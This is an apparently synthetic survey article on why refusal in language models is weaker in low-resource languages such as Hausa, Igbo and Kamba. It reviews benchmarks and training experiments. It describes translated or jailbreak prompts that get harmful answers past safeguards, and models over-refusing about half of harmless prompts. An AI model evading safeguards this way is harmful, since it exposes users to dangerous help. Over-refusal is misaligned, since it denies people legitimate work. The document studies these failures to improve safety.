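# Pretraining and fine-tuning as sources of refusal in low-resource languages

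## How a model acquires its languages and its refusals

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as one for instructions on preparing a poison. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. It is more reliable in some languages than in others, so a model that refuses a harmful question in English may answer it in Hausa or Yoruba. Refusal is least reliable in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few language technologies, however many people speak them. Models get most of their knowledge of a language in pretraining and most of their refusals in fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about which phase accounts for the weakness in low-resource languages and how far later training can repair it.

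### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and consumes by far the most text. The developer collects a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns to predict every token from the tokens before it. Formally, training lowers the quantity

−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The sum has one term per token, so a language weighs in it roughly as much as its share of the corpus. Those shares are very uneven. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, put Chinese at 0.13% of the pretraining data of LLaMA-2, a model that Meta released in 2023. That is about one part in 770. The product of this stage is a base model, which can continue a document in any language that the corpus represents well but has had no training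 in answering questions or declining them.

Developers next fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are instructions with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answer. Supervised safety training works the same way, with harmful requests as the instructions and refusals as the answers. The set also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to decline anything that looks alarming, which is called over-refusal. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset for ten African languages, includes two harmful and two harmless requests for each local scenario, so that only the intent changes within a scenario.

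Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which for a harmful prompt is normally the refusal. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards without straying far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison and needs no reward model. Write y₊ for the preferred answer to a prompt x, y₋ for the rejected answer, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before this stage. DPO then trains the model to widen the margin

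β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ]

where the constant β governs how far the model may drift from the copy. In words, the preferred answer has to gain probability relative to the rejected one.

These later stages also use mostly English. Faruna (2026) notes in *LSR*, a benchmark for West African languages, that the overwhelming majority of annotators and feedback datasets are for English. Developers often add other major languages but seldom publish how much of each they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who select preferred answers and test safety. It acknowledges that output quality varies by language, but its account of training has no breakdown by language.

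All languages share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an update on English examples can also change the model's answers in Hausa. When a behaviour trained in one language appears in another, it is called cross-lingual transfer, and much of the research on it examines the model's internal computations. A model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises a token's list based on the tokens before it, and the list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Researchers can record the hidden states for an English sentence and its Yoruba translation and measure how similar they are. They can also search for patterns that accompany refusal, such as the refusal direction, an average difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts.

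### What makes a language low-resource

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual way to classify languages by how much data they have. It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes based on their unlabelled text, estimated from Wikipedia pages, and their labelled datasets (text with human annotations) in the catalogues of two organisations that distribute language data.

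| Class | Name | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually no text, no labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Amharic, Swahili |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
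| 4 | Underdogs | Nearly as much text as class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of its class. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, yet when Joshi and colleagues counted, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The two catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali data. Kabyle, with 5.6 million speakers, is in class 1 along with Breton, which has 210,000. Class 0 contains 88% of the languages, which together have about a billion speakers.

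The classes reflect the catalogues of 2020, and languages may rank differently in a particular model's corpus. Japanese is a class 5 language, but Wang and colleagues group it with Hindi and Bengali as scarce in the pretraining data of the models they tested. The relevant quantity for any model is the amount of text in each language in its own corpus. Few developers disclose this, so studies of refusal tend to rely on resource classes or on a rough sense of how much of a language is online.

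### Four routes to a language

A model usually learns a language during its original pretraining. It learns Swahili from the Swahili pages in the corpus, along with whatever those pages convey about poisons, feuds or the law. The text is natural, but most languages have little of it.

In continued pretraining, a developer takes an existing model and resumes next-token prediction on ordinary text, mostly in the languages the developer wants the model to handle better. The AfriqueQwen3.5 models that Azime and colleagues tested are versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 with added pretraining for African languages. This training adds more text in the chosen languages but no examples of refusal, unless the developer includes them.

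Instruction tuning on translated data uses English instructions and answers that have been machine-translated into the new language. The model is trained to follow requests in that language, but the examples have the translation system's phrasing and usually reflect the concerns of English-speaking users.

Safety training on translated data applies the same procedure to harmful requests and refusals. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues used xAI's Grok 3 to write the requests and answers in English, translated them with Google's translation service, and asked native speakers to correct the results. The checked training set has 948 to 980 prompts per language. A set this small can teach a model when to decline, but it could hardly teach it Wolof from scratch, so the training has to rely on whatever ability the model already has in the language.

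Most deployed models have gone through a mixture of these. A low refusal rate in Yoruba is therefore not enough to tell whether the model had too little Yoruba text, too few Yoruba refusals, or enough of both but failed to connect them.

### The gap in refusal

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was far less safe in low-resource languages than in English. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) treat this result as the early evidence for the problem.

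In the same year, Wang and colleagues released XSafety, an early benchmark with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, covering 14 safety issues. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and had professional translators correct the results. All four models they tested did worse on average outside English. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts and 37.4% of the Bengali ones; for Vicuna, an open model, the rates were 6.0% and 81.6%. ChatGPT also judged most of the answers, using English translations, and human annotators found its verdicts correct in 88.5% of a sample. That is not accurate enough for comparing French with German, but judging errors can't explain the Bengali figures. Wang and colleagues also found that a prompt telling ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the original language cut its unsafe answers outside English by 42%.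 Evidently the model could apply some of what it had learned about safety in English to other languages, but ordinary prompts didn't get it to do so.

Faruna's LSR (the letters stand for Linguistic Safety Robustness) turned to languages with far fewer resources. In January 2026 he put 14 harmful requests per language to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They covered physical harm, toxicology, targeted violence and requests under a historical or cultural pretext. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with some 2 million speakers. Faruna proposes to express the loss as

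RCD(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN

where R_L is the refusal rate in language L, R_EN is the rate in English, and RCD stands for "refusal centroid drift". On this formula Igala comes out at about 0.61 and Yoruba at 0.39. His published values, 0.55 and 0.35, are the plain differences between the two rates. Despite its name the measure involves no hidden states.

The direction of the result is believable, but its size is doubtful. With 14 prompts, one answer changes a rate by 7 points, so about one reply determines the order of languages ranked next to each other. The automatic classifier looked for English phrases such as "cannot assist" and counted very short outputs as refusals, so it would score a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The prompts also differed in framing as well as language. The English ones were blunt, while the others used local settings such as a royal court or a collection of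 folklore. Faruna states that the model also refuses such framings in English, but he gives no separate figure for them.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which compares English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, suggests that refusal in Yoruba depends heavily on the model. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, though they refused a good share of the English ones. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate dropped by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, understood the prompts well and seldom gave harmful answers in any of the three languages. This result is hard to reconcile with Faruna's figures for a later Gemini model. Gemini may have declined between versions, but his framed prompts and English-keyed classifier seem more likely to explain the difference.

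The broadest measurements of 2026 come from AfriGuard. Azime and colleagues gave ten models prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, along with English versions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave each answer a safety score for how it handled risk and a separate score for language quality, both from 0 to 100. The safety score covers harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so it is broader than a refusal rate.

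| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

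The gap has nearly closed for the best commercial model, at 2 points, but remains at 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model that anyone can download. The judge comes from the same company as the top scorer, which is reason for some caution about first place but little reason to doubt a spread this wide. Lower-ranked models also score lower on both safety and language quality. GPT-OSS 20B could barely write the African languages but still scored 47.1 for safety. Azime and colleagues describe many such cases as "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model gives no harmful help because its answer is broken or irrelevant. Simply counting harmful answers would make such a model look safe.

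*TukaBench* (2026) is a set of jailbreak prompts for African languages, designed to get around a model's refusals. It classifies replies as harmful answers, refusals, or deflections (off-target or incoherent text). The combined share of harmful answers and deflections rises as a language's resources shrink, and explicit refusal is strongest in Swahili. Models also refused many of the benchmark's harmless prompts, often close to half, in both English and African languages. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model understood them.

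The leading developers acknowledge the problem in general terms. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, accepts that safety training can degrade outside English. The developers' own published tests reveal little about low-resource languages. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but reports only a pooled figure of 96.34% harmless answers without a system prompt. With equal numbers of prompts per language, that figure could result from 97.4% in six languages and 90% in the seventh. *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences among the same seven languages. English is the only one of the seven that appears in LSR or AfriGuard. In February 2026, Anthropic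 ran its harder over-refusal test on Claude Opus 4.6 in English only.

Research on the causes is still limited. Lemofouet and colleagues' systematic review narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies, partly by using an automatic filter and a language model. They name only three benchmarks on safety or truthfulness for African languages, including LSR. In most of the work they cover on transfer, the main explanation is uneven language coverage in pretraining. They also point to a shortage of preference data from native speakers, tokenisers that break unfamiliar scripts into fragments, and signs that refusal has a shared internal representation across languages.

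There are three competing explanations for the gap. The first is that pretraining causes it, because a model can refuse reliably only in languages it learned well from its pretraining corpus, and later training adds little. The second is that safety training transfers between languages, because a model represents a request in much the same way in every language it understands, so a refusal learned in English also applies in the others. The third and most sceptical is that cross-lingual safety is mostly superficial, and that apparent refusals in low-resource languages are often stock phrases, a general reluctance to answer, or a failure to understand the request.

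## The view that the gap is set in pretraining

Shen, Tan and colleagues (January 2024), in *The Language Barrier*, made the fullest experimental case that pretraining limits refusal in low-resource languages. They gave one model the same safety training in ten languages and found that it worked about half as well in the five with little digital text. They concluded that pretraining was the limiting factor because it had given the model too little of those languages for later training to build on. The paper tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so its rates don't describe current systems, but researchers still rely on its argument about how training works.

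### Harmful replies and irrelevant replies

Shen and colleagues started with GPT-4. They took a published set of harmful English requests and used NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, to put them into other languages. The same model translated the replies back into English, and GPT-4 itself then sorted them into three kinds. A harmful reply engages with the request. A harmless reply recognises the request as malicious and refuses it. An irrelevant reply does neither, for example because it is nonsense or merely repeats the prompt. Two measures follow from the counts:

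harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies

A refusal counts as following, since the model has to recognise a request to turn it down. Irrelevant replies lower the following rate but are excluded from the harmful rate.

| Languages (GPT-4) | Harmful rate | Following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high-resource languages, range | 0–2% | 98–100% |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% |
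| Hausa | 32% | 76% |
| Igbo | 38% | 72% |
| Kamba (spoken in Kenya) | 28% | 65% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% |
| Nine low-resource languages, average | 30% | 74% |

Shen and colleagues call the rise in harmful answers the "harmfulness curse" and the fall in relevant ones the "relevance curse". They give the low-resource figures as 35% and 80% in their introduction, but their results by language average 30% and 74%.

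Deng et al. (2024) found the same pattern in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reporting that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful output in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, still concluded from recent work that safeguards weaken sharply on input in low-resource languages. These findings don't identify the cause, because outsiders can't see what went into GPT-4 at each stage of training. Shen and colleagues needed a model they could train themselves to investigate it.

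### Safety training on Llama 2

The experiment used the base version of Llama-2-7B and a public dataset called HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of answers with a human judgement of which is better. The translation model NLLB translated the English data into nine other languages. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, the main variety of Mongolian.

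In the supervised version of the training, the model learned to produce the ethical answer to each harmful prompt, with all ten languages mixed together. For the RLHF version, Shen and colleagues first trained a multilingual reward model on the translated pairs. Write R(x, y) for the score that it gives to answer y to prompt x. Training lowers

−Σ log σ( R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋) )

where y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers, as before, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum shrinks as preferred answers pull ahead. The researchers then took the model that had already had supervised training and adjusted it for 1,000 steps towards answers with higher scores. For comparison they also tested Llama-2-chat, Meta's own chat version of the same base model. Meta has not disclosed which languages its safety data covered.

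| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised training | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Supervised training, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model's harmful rate differs by only 3 points between high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap is 13.2 points after supervised training, 12 after RLHF, and 21.4 in Llama-2-chat. Supervised training cut the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones.

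The paper prints larger reductions for the high-resource group: 23.0 points for supervised training, 14.4 for RLHF and 44.8 for Llama-2-chat. Each is exactly 3.0 points too high, which is the difference between the two groups' starting rates. Shen and colleagues probably subtracted from 80.4, the low-resource starting rate, instead of 77.4, the high-resource one. The before-and-after figures in the table match their results by language, and the contrast remains after the correction, though it is weaker.

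When Shen and colleagues trained the model on English examples alone, it learned to refuse more often in English, where the harmful rate halved from 86% to 43%, but the low-resource average hardly changed. Training on equivalent Kamba examples alone had no visible effect even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75% with supervised training and to 78% with RLHF.

The reward model failed in a similar way. It picked the preferred answer over the rejected one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would score 50%. An additional training technique meant to make reward models more consistent raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. RLHF therefore did not consistently favor the preferred answers in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo.

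### The inference to pretraining

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining by ruling out other causes. The base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, so it had no special tendency to give harmful answers in Hausa or Urdu. The gap appeared only with safety training. Every language had the same translated examples, so a shortage of refusals in the low-resource languages can't have caused it. Training on Kamba alone also failed, which makes interference from other languages an unlikely cause. They argue that the remaining difference is the amount of pretraining text in each language. On this account, a model pretrained on very little Kamba can't link a Kamba refusal to the content of a Kamba request, and a reward model built on the same base can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

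An older comparison also points to pretraining. When Wang and colleagues tested open models on XSafety, Llama-2-chat did worse than Vicuna in English but better in the other languages. They attributed the better results to Llama-2-chat's stronger base model, since Vicuna was built on the first LLaMA. But the two chat models were also fine-tuned differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model.

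If this view is right, a language may need only a modest amount of pretraining text. Shen and colleagues could class Chinese as high-resource because so much Chinese text exists, but it made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's pretraining data. Llama-2-chat still gave relevant replies to 92% of the Chinese prompts, and its harmful rate was 43% in Chinese, compared with 30% in English. The amount of pretraining text would then matter more as a threshold, which Chinese had passed and Kamba had not, than as a quantity that has to approach the English level.

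The results fit the view less well within the low-resource group. Urdu has far more text online than Kamba, so a simple version of the view predicts that it should be safer. But Llama-2-chat's harmful rate was 59% in Urdu and 44% in Kamba, and the Kamba rate was about the same as the Chinese one. GPT-4's rates in Urdu and Kamba were nearly equal. These figures are noisy, because Llama-2-chat gave a relevant reply to fewer than 40% of prompts in either language. Even so, they show no steady decline in harmful answers as the amount of text in a language grows.

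The base model's near-equality across languages is also weaker evidence than it appears. A model that has not been trained to refuse will refuse little in any language, so a gap could hardly show up at that stage. The same facts would also fit an account in which English-centred safety training creates the gap. The balanced training in ten languages is evidence against that account, so the case for pretraining depends heavily on how good the balanced training was. Shen and colleagues are more guarded in the body of the paper, where they write that the harmfulness curse "possibly" originates in scarce pretraining data.

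### What 100 prompts produce

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, which made up most of the output in this experiment. Multiplying the two published rates gives the harmful share of all replies. In the low-resource languages after supervised training, 100 prompts produce 28.2 relevant replies, of which 70.6% are harmful. That makes 19.9 harmful answers, 8.3 refusals and 71.8 irrelevant replies. The counts below come from doing the same calculation for each language, then averaging over the group and rounding.

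| Model | High-resource: harmful | Refusals | Irrelevant | Low-resource: harmful | Refusals | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 25 | 8 | 67 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| Supervised training | 22 | 16 | 62 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Supervised training, then RLHF | 22 | 12 | 66 | 18 | 5 | 76 |
| Llama-2-chat | 32 | 58 | 9 | 21 | 16 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 22 | 52 | 26 |

After supervised training, someone who sent 100 harmful requests would have received 22 harmful answers in the high-resource languages and 20 in the low-resource ones. With Llama-2-chat, the numbers are 32 and 21. The harmful rate is higher in the low-resource languages because the model rarely refused in them, and it rarely refused partly because it seldom gave any relevant reply.

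The number of harmful answers in the low-resource languages stayed at 20 after supervised training, and the three or so extra refusals replaced irrelevant replies. In the high-resource languages, refusals doubled from 8 to 16, and harmful answers fell by about 3. So the training had more effect there, as Shen and colleagues claim, but the effect was small in both groups.

Most of the Llama results are therefore about comprehension. This fits the pretraining view in one respect, since too little pretraining text would be expected to leave a model unable to follow requests. Meta's training raised Llama-2-chat's following rate from 33.0% to 90.8% in the high-resource languages, but only from 24.8% to 36.8% in the others. Yet that training may have contained almost no Hausa or Igbo, and the balanced training by Shen and colleagues used only safety examples, which they acknowledge do little for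 instruction-following. Neither shows what ordinary instruction data in these languages would have done.

In GPT-4, by contrast, the number of harmful answers did rise, from about 1 in 100 to 22 in 100. It could process the low-resource languages well enough to give a relevant reply about three times in four, and it refused in about half of all cases. Llama-2-7B was too weak in these languages to reproduce that combination, so an explanation based on its failures may not apply to a model that can process a harmful request in Igbo and answer it.

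### Translation and weak training

The argument by elimination omits translation quality, which also differs between the two groups. NLLB translated the training data, the test prompts and the replies that GPT-4 judged, and it too was trained on less text in the low-resource languages. Garbled prompts can produce irrelevant replies even from a model that knows the language, and garbled refusals are poor training examples. The risk is greatest for the reward model, which must distinguish better answers from worse ones. If translation into Kamba obscured the difference, no base model could have done much better than chance on the data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the noise and say that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

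English has a further advantage because its data needed no translation. It improved by 34 points under supervised training, more than any other language, which raises the high-resource average. The changes for individual languages overlap a good deal between the high- and low-resource groups.

| Language | Harmful rate, base model | After supervised training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
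| English | 86% | 52% | −34 |
| Spanish | 79% | 54% | −25 |
| Hausa | 89% | 69% | −20 |
| Chinese | 76% | 59% | −17 |
| Portuguese | 76% | 60% | −16 |
| Igbo | 82% | 70% | −12 |
| Halh Mongolian | 83% | 73% | −10 |
| French | 70% | 62% | −8 |
| Urdu | 74% | 68% | −6 |
| Kamba | 74% | 73% | −1 |

Translated safety data had a clear effect on this measure in Hausa, which improved more than Chinese, Portuguese or French. Excluding English lowers the high-resource group's average reduction from 20.0 points to 16.5, compared with 9.8 in the low-resource group. A difference remains, but it doesn't support the abstract's statement that training in lower-resource languages "yields minimal improvement".

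The training was also weak in every language. More than half of the relevant English replies were still harmful after supervised training. RLHF, applied to the supervised model, then raised the harmful rate from 57.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource languages and from 70.6% to 78.0% in the low-resource ones. The reward model was right 63% of the time, which may be too inaccurate to guide training in any language. That is a reason to give the RLHF result little weight as evidence about low-resource languages in particular.

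The supervised result is not explained by Shen and colleagues' use of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When they trained all the weights instead, the low-resource harmful rate was 70.0%, almost the same as the 70.6% with LoRA. The number and quality of the examples might still have limited what the model could learn.

Stronger training can reduce harmful output in low-resource languages without any change to pretraining. Llama-2-chat's harmful rate in these languages was 23.4 points below the base model's, a larger drop than the weaker supervised training achieved in high-resource languages. Deng et al. likewise reported much less unsafe output from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it on automatically generated multilingual safety data. However, Llama-2-chat also has the widest gap between the two groups of languages. Although the low-resource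 languages improved, pretraining may well have determined how much each language gained from the same training.

### The ALMA comparison

A direct way to test this view is to add low-resource text to a model's pretraining, repeat the safety training and measure whether refusal improves. Shen and colleagues ran such a test with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining for translation. They gave it the same supervised safety training as the original model.

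| Model after supervised safety training | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| ALMA-7B-Pretrain | 55.0% | 68.2% | 40.0% | 29.8% |

They conclude that more low-resource text in pretraining eases both curses somewhat. They base this on ALMA's training data, which included Flores-200, a collection of human translations that covers many low-resource languages.

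Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023), who developed ALMA, describe its training differently in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*. In the first stage, they continued the model's pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary web text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. They used Flores-200 only in the second stage, along with other human translations, and only for pairs of English with the other five languages. Shen and colleagues used ALMA-7B-Pretrain, which went through only the first stage, according to the documentation on Replicate's *alma-7b* page. It had therefore received no added text in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh or Urdu, and no Flores-200 data.

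The results are what one would expect from that. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Per 100 low-resource prompts, ALMA and Llama 2 each gave about 20 harmful answers, and ALMA gave roughly one more refusal. With so few relevant replies, the 2.4-point drop could easily be due to chance. If the improvement is real, it came from text in other languages, which would support transfer between languages more than the need to pretrain on each one.

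ALMA does provide good evidence on the related question of whether continued pretraining can give a model a language it lacks. Icelandic was the scarcest of the six languages, with 0.3 billion words in the source corpus against 74 billion for German, and Llama-2-7B could hardly write it. Xu and colleagues measured translation from English into Icelandic with COMET, an automatic score that tracks human ratings fairly well. The base model scored 43.8. Fine-tuning on human translations alone raised the score to 45.8, although only about 2,000 of these were for Icelandic. Continued pretraining alone, on text that was 8% Icelandic, raised it to 83.7, and continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning raised it to 85.5.

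This supports the importance of pretraining more strongly than anything in the ALMA comparison by Shen and colleagues, but it concerns the ability to translate, which may not carry over to refusal. Testing the same two models in Icelandic could have helped to settle that question, but Shen and colleagues did not test Icelandic. If equal safety training had made ALMA refuse harmful Icelandic requests much more reliably than Llama 2, the added text would have been the obvious cause.

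### The pretraining bottleneck in 2026

The most prominent recent statement of this view is *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that a "pre-training bottleneck" makes later safety training structurally ineffective in low-resource languages. They reviewed 207 studies of language-model safety and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

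Lucas and colleagues' evidence for the bottleneck comes largely from the experiment on Llama 2. They cite the base model's rates of 77.4% and 80.4%, the wider gap in Llama-2-chat, and reward-model accuracy of 63–66% and 49–50%, the figures Shen and colleagues obtained with and without the additional technique. They acknowledge that the main numbers come mostly from this one source and need independent replication. The number of studies in their review therefore adds little to the evidence on this point.

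Lucas and colleagues also misreport some of the findings they cite. They report that GPT-4's harmful output rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, but the published GPT-4 results don't include English, and the low-resource average is 30%. They cite the same 2024 paper for GPT-5's behavior in Javanese, although the paper tested GPT-4 and predates GPT-5. They extend the relevance curse to refusals of legitimate questions, whereas Shen and colleagues defined it as irrelevant replies to harmful ones. They also state that reward models stay at chance regardless of model size, but the experiment used a single 7-billion-parameter base model, so it provides no evidence about the effect of size.

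The one new test by Lucas and colleagues evaluated 20 safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, on standard American English and 50 other English dialects. The dialects share most of their pretraining data, so the design rules out translation and script as causes. Without further training, the classifiers were right 82.8% of the time on standard English and 67.1% on average across the dialects. Adding a few examples to the prompt cut the gap from 15.7 points to 1.8, mainly because accuracy on standard English fell to 67.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on dialect data cut the gap to 0.2 points or less, with accuracy at 97.4%.

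They emphasise that the fine-tuned classifiers still missed harmful text more often for speakers of six of the dialects, by 5.6 to 6.4 points. In their reading, fine-tuning can't fully recover what pretraining underweighted. But fine-tuning closed almost the whole gap in accuracy, which is the larger result and points the other way. The dialects were varieties of a language the models already handled very well, and the task was to label text, with no refusal involved. The experiment is therefore compatible with a pretraining bottleneck for Kamba or Igbo but can't establish one.

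Their proposed remedy also blurs the line between pretraining and fine-tuning. They recommend "safety context distillation" during pretraining, which would teach a model what counts as abuse or as legitimate discussion in a given place. They cite reductions in harm of 78–89% from earlier work but did not test the method themselves. They say it needs only purpose-built safety data, orders of magnitude smaller than a general pretraining corpus. Training of that size and kind resembles fine-tuning, and if it works as well as they say, a lack of ordinary text in the language can't be an absolute barrier.

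Lucas and colleagues also say that the bottleneck account would fail if multilingual RLHF matched the gains from safety context distillation without any change to pretraining, if better tokenisation alone closed the gap in reward-model accuracy, or if a reward model trained only on high-resource languages scored answers in low-resource languages just as accurately. The last result would be possible only if the model represented an answer in Hausa in much the same way as its English equivalent.

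## The view that safety training carries over through shared meaning

Several research groups have found evidence that pretraining leads a model to represent meaning in a way that is partly shared across languages, at least in the middle layers. On this view, the model often represents the meaning of a harmful request in Hausa but answers it anyway, because safety training tied refusal to the wording of a few high-resource languages. That would make the weakness easier to fix than Shen and colleagues suggest, since a developer could change the safety training without first finding much more Hausa text.

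### English-only training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models to avoid producing toxic text such as insults, threats and obscenities. They used DPO on 24,576 prompts, all in English, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages including Arabic, Korean and Indonesian. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic scorer rated their toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

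| Model | Before training | After English-only DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in them, under 2% of the total. BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when they trained it that way. After training, all six models wrote less fluently by an automatic measure, and Llama 3 and Aya-23 also produced less varied text. BLOOM 7.1B lost almost no general ability on exam-style tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

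### Neurons that serve many languages

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues examined the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that sits in every layer of the model. Each neuron j has a key vector k_j, which detects a pattern in the hidden state x, and a value vector v_j, which the neuron adds to the hidden state when the pattern is present. The output of the block is

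MLP(x) = Σ_j g(k_j · x) v_j

where the function g passes strong matches and damps weak ones. A value vector makes some words more likely to come next. If a neuron's key matches toxic prompts and its value favours toxic words, the neuron helps to produce toxic text.

To search the 196,608 neurons of mGPT for such units, they trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from ordinary English comments, then picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the classifier's direction. Of those 100, 36 were active when English prompts led to toxic continuations. Many of the 36 raise the probability of the same kind of word in several languages at once. One does this for sexual vocabulary in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Toxic prompts in the other languages activated the same neurons. Li and colleagues call this "dual multilinguality", because both the keys and the values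 work across languages.

They measured these activations in mGPT before applying DPO, when the model had only been pretrained, so the common neurons must have come from pretraining. English DPO then lowered their activity in all the languages, which explains how training in one language could reduce toxicity in sixteen others.

To test whether the neurons cause toxic output, Li and colleagues changed their activity directly, without any training. Turning down all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the scorer's scale of 0 to 1. When they turned up four neurons linked to sexual content, the model completed the harmless opening "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. They could not identify a toxic theme for more than a third of the 36 neurons, so their interpretation of individual neurons is less certain than the result for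 the whole group.

### Predicting which languages benefit

If safety training carries over through shared representations, it should help more in languages that the model represents more like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by bilingual sentence retrieval. For 200 toxic prompts in each language, they checked how often the English sentence with the most similar hidden state was the correct translation. They then compared this accuracy with the percentage fall in toxicity after English-only DPO.

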